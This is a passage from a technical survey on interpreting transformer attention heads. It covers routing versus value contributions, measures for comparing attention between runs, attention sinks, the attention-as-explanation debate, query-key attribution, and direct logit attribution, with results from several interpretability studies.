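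Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so subtracting one model's value vectors from the other's would be meaningless. Their residual streams may represent the same information along unrelated directions, and a head's number doesn't indicate what the head with that number does in the other model. One can still compare how much each head changes its own model's logits. Checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare, because the later one started from the coordinates of the earlier one.

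Scaling a value vector is another ambiguous change. Suppose a head multiplies each value $v_j$ by a non-negative number $g_j$. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, shows that

$$\sum_j a_j\,g_jv_j = Z\sum_j \tilde a_j\,v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j a_jg_j, \qquad \tilde a_j = \frac{a_jg_j}{Z},$$

as long as $Z$ is greater than zero. The proof only multiplies and divides by $Z$. The new weights $\tilde a_j$ again sum to one, so scaling the values is equivalent to a change of attention followed by a scaling of the whole head output.

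In run 1 of the example, halving the value of token 1 lowers the total from 1.4 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A head with the original values and attention of (⅔, ⅓) would produce 1, and multiplying that by $Z = 0.6$ gives the same total. An ordinary head can't scale its output this way because its attention must sum to one. But it can come close by attending to a token whose value is near zero, and many heads use the first token of the text like this. With attention of 0.4 and 0.2 on the two tokens and 0.4 on a token with a value of zero, the total is also 0.6. The write is then the same as when the value of token 1 is halved, but the recorded attention probabilities are different.

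A value term can therefore have effects that we would normally attribute to routing. Wang studied this in models with a learned gate on each value, which can suppress irrelevant content but can also shrink the head's output when nothing in the text is relevant. To separate the two benefits, Wang trained models with a mechanism for each. With 10 million parameters, the ability to attend to nothing reduced the validation loss by 0.0185, and adding a gate based on the length of the value vector gave no further gain. With 350 million, the ability to attend to nothing reduced the loss by 0.0103, and the gate reduced it by a further 0.0084. The standard error of the 0.0103 reduction is also 0.0084, from only three seeds, so it is unclear how much each mechanism contributed in the larger model.

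However, the equivalence covers only values that change in length but not direction. In the main example, token 1's score goes from 2 to −0.5. Multiplying by a non-negative factor can't produce that change, so token 1's value term is not equivalent to a routing change.

Some changes in attention have no effect on a head's output. For example, if one token's projected value vector lies exactly halfway between those of two others, moving 0.2 of the head's attention from that token to the other two, 0.1 each, leaves the output the same. Brunner and colleagues prove that such changes must exist in long texts. A head's value vectors have only $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers each, so when there are more tokens than that, some vectors are combinations of others. Since attention must sum to one, a text of $n$ tokens has at least $n - d_{\text{head}} - 1$ independent ways to change the attention without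 changing the output, which is 135 for 200 tokens and a head dimension of 64.

Effective attention is what remains of the attention after removing the part that cannot affect the output. In BERT, an older language model with 64-dimensional heads, effective and raw attention were identical for sequences shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as sequences grew longer. Raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaks at the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. This peak disappeared in effective attention, so the attention to that token had little effect on the heads' output.

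Later papers have criticised the argument. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative attention pattern only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it, a stricter condition than summing to one. This seems a reasonable objection to the claim that a head's attention is arbitrary, but it is weaker when comparing two runs, because the model produced both patterns. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that effective attention can have negative weights and so is no longer a probability distribution, as Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged. It proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a distribution.

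The routing term multiplies $\Delta A$ by the values of run 1, so it is zero whenever the change in attention would not affect the output with those values. Two attention maps can therefore differ greatly while the routing term is zero. If the values also change, the same shift of attention can still affect the output through the interaction term.

Projecting on the answer direction can also hide effects that act through later layers. Attention can move between tokens that have the same projection but carry quite different information for those layers. The projected routing term would then be zero, even though the head's indirect effect could be large, so it is worth computing the length of the full routing vector as well.

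### Routing and value terms in three models

*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) used the routing and value terms to compare GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the main task, binding, the prompt gives each of two people an attribute, such as a colour, and the model has to supply the attribute of the person asked about.

Shu used a method that estimates which change in the input lies behind an activation in a middle layer. The estimate relies on the model's local derivatives, which differ between the original prompt and one with a changed attribute. Rather than splitting the recorded output of individual heads, Shu updated either the routing part of the attention derivatives, $(\delta A)V$, or the value part, $A(\delta V)$, and then added a quarter of the estimated change to the input. The error measures how far the model's response was from its response to a quarter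 of the real change. No response at all would give an error of 1.

| Model | Error with routing update | Error with value update | Smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.940 | 1.011 | Routing |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 1.000 | Routing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.011 | 0.994 | Value |

The 95% intervals for all three differences exclude zero, so the order probably differs between the models on these prompts. But most of the errors are close to 1. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, neither update reproduced much of the real response, so it would be wrong to conclude that Llama's heads work mainly through values. The updates also didn't fully separate routing from values, since the routing update used the new values as coefficients and the value update used the new attention.

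Llama's result depended on the layout of the prompt too. With the attributes at token positions 2 and 8, counting from zero, the value update had an error 0.032 lower than the routing update. With the attributes at positions 7 and 11, the difference was only 0.001, and its interval included zero. Each layout had 16 groups of prompts. The layouts also differed in spacing and context, so the reason the results differed is unknown.

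On prompts about subject-verb agreement, none of the three models showed a clear difference between the two updates. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, updating the derivatives of the normalisation and feed-forward blocks reduced the error by 0.223 and 0.060 respectively, while updating those of all the attention components reduced it by only 0.015 and 0.008.

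## Checking whether two runs attend to the same tokens

The routing term depends on the value vectors as well as the attention probabilities. Many studies begin by comparing only the probabilities, which is simpler. This comparison can show whether attention moved and between which tokens, but not whether the movement mattered, since some changes in attention have no effect on a head's output.

### Measures of similarity

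Let $a$ and $b$ be a head's attention probabilities over matched tokens in runs 1 and 2, at the position under study. Researchers usually compare them with one of five measures.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | $a\cdot b\,/\,(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$ | Changes among tokens with small weights |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_j \lvert a_j-b_j\rvert$ | Which tokens gained and which lost |
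| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12\text{KL}(a,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(b,m)$, with $m=\tfrac12(a+b)$ | Which tokens gained and which lost |
| Top-token agreement | Share of prompts on which the same token gets the most attention | Everything below first place |
| Attention mass per region | $\sum_{j\in R}a_j$ compared with $\sum_{j\in R}b_j$, for a group of tokens $R$ | Movement within the region |

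Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of attention that moved. Along the answer direction, the routing term cannot exceed, in size, the total variation multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest token scores in run 1. In the two-token example of the previous section, 0.1 of the attention moved between tokens with scores of 2 and −1, so the limit is 0.30. The routing term was −0.30, which reaches the limit because attention could only move between those two tokens.

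The Jensen-Shannon divergence is built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p,q)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/q_j)$, which depends on the ratio between the two attention weights on each token. It therefore gives more weight than total variation to a token whose attention rises from 0.001 to 0.03. The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 0.69 with natural logarithms. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare each head before and after fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence changes if the two models are swapped, and it can become very large if one model gives almost no attention to a token that the other attends to.

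The comparison also depends on how many positions it includes. *DeformAr* (2025) flattens a head's whole attention matrix into a vector and computes the cosine similarity between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models. This is reasonable for a general survey of what fine-tuning changed. But if the answer depends on the last position, a change there affects only one row of the matrix and may barely change the similarity.

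Mass per region is the only one of the five that doesn't require each token to have a counterpart in the other run, which makes it useful for prompts of different lengths. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, found that heads in layers 8 to 22 gave more attention across the boundary between query and document after fine-tuning.

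### Weight on the first token

The first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, is called an attention sink when it receives a large share of a head's attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps information from mixing too much between positions.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, measured how little attention remains for other tokens. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on texts of about 8,000 tokens and looked at cases in which a head gave the first token about 0.6 of its attention. The largest weight on any other token averaged 0.036. The first token's value vector was also close to zero in length. If the first token receives at least $1-\delta$ of the attention and its value vector has a length of at most $\varepsilon$, then the head output satisfies

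$$\lVert z\rVert \le \varepsilon + \delta V_{\max},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest other value vector. A head that gives the first token 0.9 of its attention can therefore produce little more than a tenth of what it could produce by attending to a single other token.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that controls robots from images and instructions. In the model's second layer, the first token received 0.78 of the attention and all the image tokens together received 0.012. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.73, while the median length for the image tokens was 12.50.

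Attention sinks make two runs' attention maps look more alike than they are on the tokens that affect the output. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.70 of its attention in both runs. Two other tokens get 0.25 and 0.05 in run 1, but 0.05 and 0.25 in run 2. The second column below leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to one.

| Measure | All tokens | Without the first token |
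|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Same top token | Yes | No |

The head has swapped its preference between the two content tokens, yet the cosine similarity is still 0.93. This problem affects cosine similarity most because it multiplies large weights by large weights.

Rescaling can also hide a change. If the first token's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the other tokens' combined weight falls to a fifth, and the head's output may shrink by about as much. The rescaled weights could still be identical in both runs, so it is best to report the first token's share separately and then compare the rest.

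The two runs should also begin with the same token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that when a model was trained with a beginning marker as the first token, removing the marker eliminated the model's attention sink and sharply reduced its performance. Code that adds the marker to only one of the two prompts could therefore create a large difference in attention unrelated to the prompts' content.

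*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each head a sink score based on how strongly it attends to the first token. Ablating any one high-scoring head had little effect on performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Similar attention maps in these heads are therefore weak evidence that two runs process the text in the same way.

However, a token that attracts a lot of attention may still carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of research on attention sinks, notes that vision-language models also have sinks, on image patches with little information. It cites work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects the output. One should check the length of a token's value vector before excluding it.

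### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention can explain a model's prediction. The models were mostly recurrent networks, which processed a text word by word and then combined the results with a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two conditions for treating attention as an explanation. Attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They found that neither condition held consistently. On text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In simpler models that processed each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. A likely reason is that a recurrent network's vector for one word already contains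 information about its neighbours, so it matters less which word receives the attention.

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction. In a negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Replacement weights that favoured other words, including "was", left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that pointing to the words that attention highlights as the cause of the prediction is misleading.

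Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument based on replacement weights. A trained part of the model computes its attention, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any single model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer one explanation among several, so another pattern doesn't refute it.

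They then trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, but the new attention differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the new attention was equally meaningful, they used it to weight words in a simple classifier that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the original attention gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905, and the new attention gave 0.700. The original also did much better on two other datasets, but on a fourth, about anaemia, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.931 and 0.932.

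Another of their tests gave every word equal attention, which lowered the F1 score on one set of news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. Replacing the attention weights on such a task proves little, because they hardly affect the score.

Later work also found problems with the reply. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), requiring a new model to copy every prediction, including mistakes, pushes its attention towards the original's and so limits the search for different attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the same training did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

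The two sides were partly defending different claims. Jain and Wallace were right that an attention heat map isn't evidence of a cause, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that attention weights no model computes are a poor alternative explanation. In a comparison of two natural runs, the model has computed both attention patterns, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection doesn't apply. Jain and Wallace's concern remains, because two different patterns may still lead to the same output.

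### A baseline for normal variation

Attention changes with almost any change in wording, so a difference between two runs is hard to interpret without knowing how much attention varies when the behaviour stays the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this variation for retrained models, using eight that differed only in their random seed. Attention hardly changed on a sentiment dataset, but on hospital records of patients without diabetes the seed alone changed it considerably, which made the large differences found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

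To compare two prompts, one can write several paraphrases of each that keep the model's answer, and use the attention distance between paraphrases of the same prompt as a baseline. The distance between the two original prompts should be clearly larger. If the originals differ by 0.20 in total variation and paraphrases differ by 0.15 on average, most of the difference could come from wording. Paraphrases rarely have matching tokens, so one usually has to compare attention on regions such as "question" or "option B". For generated answers, one can also compare several samples from the same prompt.

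Paraphrases do not show how much training alone changes attention, so a comparison of checkpoints also needs another seed or a placebo model.

The baseline for cosine similarity can be far above zero. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. Heads at the same relative depth had an average similarity of 0.894, but pairing heads by layer number, which matched layers with different roles, still gave 0.631. The 0.894 should therefore be judged against a baseline of about 0.6. The figure for completely unrelated heads is unknown.

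If a head counts as changed when its attention difference exceeds 95% of the baseline comparisons, about seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be counted by chance. Selecting heads on half of the prompts and checking them on the other half reduces these false positives.

### Attention shifts in five vision-language models

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* combines a regional measure with interventions. The researchers used 467 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They ran each model twice on the same picture, asking in one run what colour the strawberry in the picture was and in the other what colour a strawberry usually is. The models answered the second question correctly only 18–56% of the time. The researchers kept the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 per model.

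To find the important heads, the researchers replaced each head's output at the last position with its output from the other run, in both directions, and measured how much of the difference between the answers this transferred. They selected the 2.5–4.8% of heads whose effects were more than two standard deviations from the average. Most of these were "promoting" heads, whose outputs moved the answer towards that of the run the outputs came from. They then set the outputs of all promoting heads to zero.

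| Model | Promoting heads | "Usual colour" answers that changed | "Picture" answers that changed | Shift in image attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 0.22 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 0.05 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% | Near 0 |

The last column gives the attention on all image tokens in the "picture" run minus that in the "usual colour" run, averaged over the selected heads. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, about a fifth of these heads' attention moved from the image to the text when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, the heads kept between 0.5 and 0.9 of their attention on the image for both questions. They were just as important to the answer, at least as measured by ablation.

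Exchanging the outputs of PaliGemma's heads between runs changed the answer, so those outputs must have differed. If the attention probabilities were the same in both runs, the value vectors at the attended tokens must have differed.

This may be because PaliGemma lets image and question tokens attend to each other, so the value vectors at the image tokens can depend on the question. With a causal mask, image tokens that come before the question have the same value vectors in both runs, so a head's output can differ only if its attention shifts or it takes different content from the text.

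The evidence for changed content is strong but incomplete, because the measure sums attention over all image tokens. A PaliGemma head could move its attention from the strawberry to the background without changing the total. Some of the attention may also go to image patches that act as sinks. Comparing the weights on individual tokens would show whether attention moved within the image, and patching the values would test directly whether the content matters.

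Only a few of the important heads wrote the answer directly. The researchers projected the difference between each head's outputs in the two runs onto the vocabulary. In every model, a few late heads had the picture's colour among their top 20 tokens in over 80% of examples. Most of the others almost never did, so their effect probably passed through later parts of the model.

The selected heads were not specific to colours. On a second set of pictures, with scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, the same procedure selected 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Ablating the promoting heads selected on this second set changed 38–59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4–14% of those based on the picture. The samples were small, at 17 to 33 pictures per model.

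Both experiments varied the question, so the attention shift may partly reflect how the models process the two wordings. When the researchers varied the picture instead, 61% of the heads they selected were also in the original set. This reduces the concern, but *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* recommends an experiment that varies both the question and the picture.

### Whether routing scores find the heads that matter

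Researchers sometimes use a routing measure to decide which heads to study. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested one such measure against interventions. They trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One checkpoint was a dense model, which could use all its weights, and the other had 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

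For each of nine tasks, the study extracted a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to preserve the model's behaviour. A head's routing score was the number of the circuit's connections that passed through it, so it does not measure how similar two attention maps are. The study took the ten highest-scoring heads for each task, 90 selections in all, and counted how many were among the 100 heads whose ablation or patching had the largest effect on that task.

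| Intervention | Dense model | 75% of weights at zero | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the head output with its mean | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 8.8 |
| Replacing it with the output from another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 8.8 |

The score did three to five times better than chance, so it is useful for making a shortlist. But 59 of the 90 heads it selected in the dense model were not among the 100 most important by mean ablation. Chance here also means picking heads at random from the whole model. The selected heads were concentrated in certain layers, so part of the advantage may come from choosing the right layers.

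Tied scores caused another problem. In a related comparison, the top-ten lists of heads from a dense and a sparse model had an overlap of 0.666, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no shared heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by choosing the lower-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so almost all of the apparent agreement came from how the heads were numbered.

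### Why the attention scores moved

If the two runs attend to different tokens, the next step is to find the cause. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes query-key attribution, a method developed at Anthropic that explains attention scores before the softmax.

The method first rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. These are directions that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. Suppose the vector at the attending position is $x_i=\sum_m \alpha_m f_m$ and the vector at the source token is $x_j=\sum_n \beta_n f_n$, where the sums also include a bias and the part that the features fail to capture. Leaving out the constant scaling, the score is

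$$s_{ij}=x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top=\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m\beta_n\,f_mW_{QK}f_n^\top.$$

The attention score is the exact sum of terms that each belong to one pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Subtracting one run's terms from the other's shows which pairs account for the change in score.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt said red. They found one group of heads that attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and another group that did so when it was wrong. In the first group, the pair of yellow and banana features raised the score, while the pair of red and banana features lowered it. These effects were reversed in the second group.

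They tested this explanation on the "yellow" prompt by strengthening a red feature and weakening a yellow one in only the query input of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This is much better evidence than the attribution alone, because it shows the features control both the attention and the answer.

Changing one head's attention is often not enough to change a model's prediction. When a sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues prevented this by removing a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys, but they had to do so in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they kept the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, apparently because other heads had been changing their attention to compensate.

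The main limitation is the softmax. A token can lose attention even though its own score is unchanged, because another token's score has risen. Kamath and colleagues have the attributions for all positions, but they still have to look for such competition by hand. For two chosen tokens $j$ and $k$, the softmax gives a simple relation:

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}=s_{ij}-s_{ik}.$$

The scores here include the usual scaling. In the earlier example, attention to the two tokens went from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, so the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights fell from 1.39 to 0.85. We could divide this fall of 0.54 among pairs of features by subtracting the second token's attributions from the first token's in each run, and then comparing the runs.

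The division depends on the quality of the features, and much of the change would remain unexplained if they left a large part uncaptured. Models that rotate queries and keys to encode position need an extra step, because $W_{QK}$ then depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two features can contribute different amounts in two prompts just because the tokens carrying them are farther apart in one.

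## Measuring what a head reads and writes

An attention map leaves out the value vectors and the output projection, so it can't show what a head takes from the tokens it attends to. Several measures add different amounts of the remaining computation, and they can rank the same tokens differently.

### From attention to contributions

The simplest correction takes account of length. Let $\tilde v_j = v_jW_O$ be the projected value vector of source token $j$. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying the attention on a token by the length of this vector:

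$$A_{ij}\,\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert.$$

This score is the length of the source contribution, so it is low for an attention sink with a value vector near zero. But it doesn't measure direction, and two long contributions can cancel if they point in opposite directions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the cosine similarity between projected value vectors and outputs in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.012, so many contributions pointed partly against the output they were part of.

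Their own measure, the contribution weight, includes direction. If $o_i = z_iW_O$ is the head's write, the weight of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\times\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\times\cos(\tilde v_j, o_i).$$

The weight of a source token is the product of its attention, relative length and alignment with the write. The weights sum to one because the source contributions sum to the write. Unlike attention probabilities, weights can be negative, which means that the token's contribution opposes the write.

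The example below uses invented numbers. The first coordinate of each projected value vector is its component along the answer direction, and the second stands for everything else.

| Token | Attention | Projected value | Attention × length | Contribution weight | Score on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (0, 6) | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (10, 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1 |

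The head writes (1, 2). Token 1 gets the most attention, but its contribution points slightly against the write, and only the contribution weight shows this. Token 2 contributes most of the write. Only token 3, which gets a tenth of the attention, contributes directly towards one of the answers.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measures on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the projected values of the highest or lowest tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Contribution weights best identified the tokens the model needed, and adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did. The main experiment left attention sinks intact, so the good result for contribution weights applies mainly to ordinary tokens. When sinks could also be zeroed, zeroing the tokens with the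 most attention made the models collapse immediately.

In a regression on Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Attention multiplied by relative length explained 58%, and attention multiplied by alignment explained 83%. For the first token, attention explained only 8%, while length and alignment together explained 73%. These figures suggest that an attention map is a fair guide to how much later tokens contribute, but a poor guide for the first token. They don't show what the model's predictions depend on.

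The first token also does more than absorb attention. Its value vectors had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' value vectors averaged about +0.2 with one another, so attending to the first token subtracts a little from what the head collects elsewhere. When the researchers gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse, so a short value vector is not enough reason to ignore a token.

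Contribution weights can mislead in comparisons between two runs, because each run has its own write in the denominator. Suppose two tokens contribute (2, 0) and (0, 2) in run 1, so their weights are both 0.5. In run 2, the first token still contributes (2, 0) but the second contributes (0, 4), and the first token's weight falls to 0.2 even though its contribution hasn't changed. It is safer to subtract the source contributions themselves, or to project them onto the same direction in both runs.

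### Projecting on the answer

The usual direction is the answer direction, and researchers call the projection of a write on it direct logit attribution. For each source token it gives the same score as in the algebraic split:

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\bigl(\tilde v_j\cdot(u_a-u_b)\bigr).$$

The second factor is the answer-aligned content at the token. The rest of the projected value vector, however long, contributes nothing.

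*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* introduces LOCOS, a method that uses this score to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. It is meant for questions whose answer the model can't find by matching words. For example, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower. In the paper's illustration, one head gives the tower 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing towards "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and scores 1.3. If answer-aligned content were equal at every position, ranking heads by this score would be the same as ranking them by attention, apart from the effect of that content's size and sign.

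LOCOS adds up the scores inside the passage that holds the answer and subtracts the average for an equally long stretch of other text. This removes heads that push towards the answer from everywhere. But the resulting score measures how concentrated a head's contribution is, not its total size. In an example with illustrative numbers, the 12 tokens of the passage contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Adjusting for length shrinks the 58.3 to 0.23, so the head gets a high score although most of its push comes from outside the passage. Someone explaining a difference in logits should therefore keep the totals.

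The main test used NoLiMa, a set of questions about long texts in which each question shares few words with the relevant passage. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers disabled the 50 heads ranked highest by each method and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on 800 new questions. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the 50 heads were selected | ROUGE-L afterwards |
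|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention alone, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Attention to the token the model then produces, ranked on a literal copying task | 0.292 |
| The same rule, ranked on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling randomly selected heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were disabled. Disabling only five heads selected by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.321, while disabling five selected by the literal copying rule left it at 0.406.

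The copying rule, from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, is a weak baseline on NoLiMa because the token a head attends to is rarely the token the model produces. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that about half of the advantage over the copying rule came from subtracting the rest of the text and the other half from measuring what the heads write.

This half was not equally reliable in all six models. In Qwen3-32B, disabling the heads selected by LOCOS lowered the score to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for heads selected by attention alone. The two methods gave similar scores in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, selecting by attention had the larger effect: disabling 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads selected by LOCOS.

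The intervention also let the heads keep writing. The paper describes it as mean ablation, but the researchers replaced each head's query with an average query that didn't depend on the text. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero.) Each head then spread its attention in a way that depended little on the question, and still wrote whatever it collected. The results are therefore strong evidence that the answers depend on where these heads attend, but weaker evidence about content. A head whose attention was already nearly uniform would look unimportant even if its values mattered a lot.

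Disabling the same heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near their normal levels, so the models were not generally damaged. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and in OLMo, disabling the heads chosen by the copying rule lowered accuracy on this benchmark more. The best measure for finding important heads seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

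LOCOS projects onto the correct token alone, $u_a$, which can mislead when the question is why a model preferred one answer to another. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would get a high score for "Yuki" without making the model more likely to choose Yuki over another name. Projecting onto the difference $u_a-u_b$ removes this shared increase.

### When routing and content disagree

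Two studies of vision models measured attention and content separately in the same heads. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models several photographs mixed with text and asked which of four captions described the picture containing, for example, a zebra. At the last mention of the zebra, they added up each head's attention to each picture. The best head in each model gave the right picture the most attention in 87–92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. They called such heads pointers.

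They then trained a small network to pick the right picture from 1,200 candidates using each head's output. With the best heads, which they called writers, the network picked correctly 47–60% of the time. Fewer than half of the top 100 pointers (35 to 47) were also among the top 100 writers. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random lists of 100 from over 1,000 heads would share fewer than ten on average.

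The word "writer" is imprecise because Park and colleagues trained the network on the head output before the output projection. In the terms used here, they measured what a head had gathered rather than what it wrote. The lists also split a continuous quantity into groups. Even from the median head's output, the network picked the right picture in 8–10% of cases, about a hundred times the chance rate.

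To find out which heads the models used, Park and colleagues set head outputs to zero while the models processed yes-or-no questions about one of several pictures. Removing heads on both lists reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a smaller and less consistent effect, and removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads. A trained network can evidently extract information from a head's output that the model's answer doesn't depend on.

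This is good evidence for measuring both properties, but it doesn't show whether a head needs both. Heads on both lists may also score highest on each, so their larger effect could come from having one property strongly. The four models are built on two underlying language models, so they are less independent than they seem.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) found a sharper division in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens. The researchers compared pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two objects of the same kind, such as two zebras. They matched the two groups on the distance and direction between patches, because proximity alone had separated the groups quite well (an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

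In all eight models, query or key similarity, or the attention between patches, separated individuals better than value similarity did. The best of these routing measures reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the residual stream that feeds both queries and values. At the same heads, however, value similarity was the better guide to category, such as whether two individuals were both zebras.

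In another experiment, the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture. In a late layer of the model DINOv2, each copy's patches attended to a different region. When the researchers moved one copy, its region moved with it and the other copy's region stayed nearly still.

If a head attends to one zebra in run 1 and the other in run 2, its attention map changes greatly, but its output changes only as much as the two zebras' values differ. Cosine similarity between the values can't rule out a small difference that later layers rely on, so one has to measure the change in what the head writes.

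### Between the write and the logits

Even a correct measurement of the write doesn't determine its effect. The final normalisation is the easiest complication to handle. In models that divide the final residual stream by its root mean square $s$ and multiply each channel by a learned number, collected in $\gamma$, the direct contribution of a write $o$ is

$$\frac{(o\odot\gamma)\cdot(u_a-u_b)}{s},$$

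where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors channel by channel. With the $s$ of the run itself, the contributions of all heads, feed-forward blocks, biases and the embedding add up exactly to the logit difference. If the top of the fraction is 6 in both runs, but $s$ is 2 in run 1 and 3 in run 2, the head contributes 3 and then 2. Its write is the same, and it loses a third of its effect because other components made the final stream longer. A comparison should report this part separately. The sum is also only an account of what happened in each run. Removing the write would change $s$ as well, so its contribution isn't exactly what the model would lose.

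Cancellation between heads is harder to see from a ranked list. If one head adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 5, both will appear near the top even though their net effect on it is zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone address this with a version of the contribution weight that compares each source contribution with the summed write of all heads in the layer. These weights sum to one over all heads and tokens, and a head that opposes the others gets a negative total. This version covers only heads in the same layer, so a head that a later layer cancels can still look important.

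The most serious gap in direct projection is that it omits indirect effects through later layers. An early head may write nothing along the answer direction and still be necessary for the answer. Later layers also sometimes remove what an early head wrote along that direction, so a head can have a large projection without being necessary for the answer.

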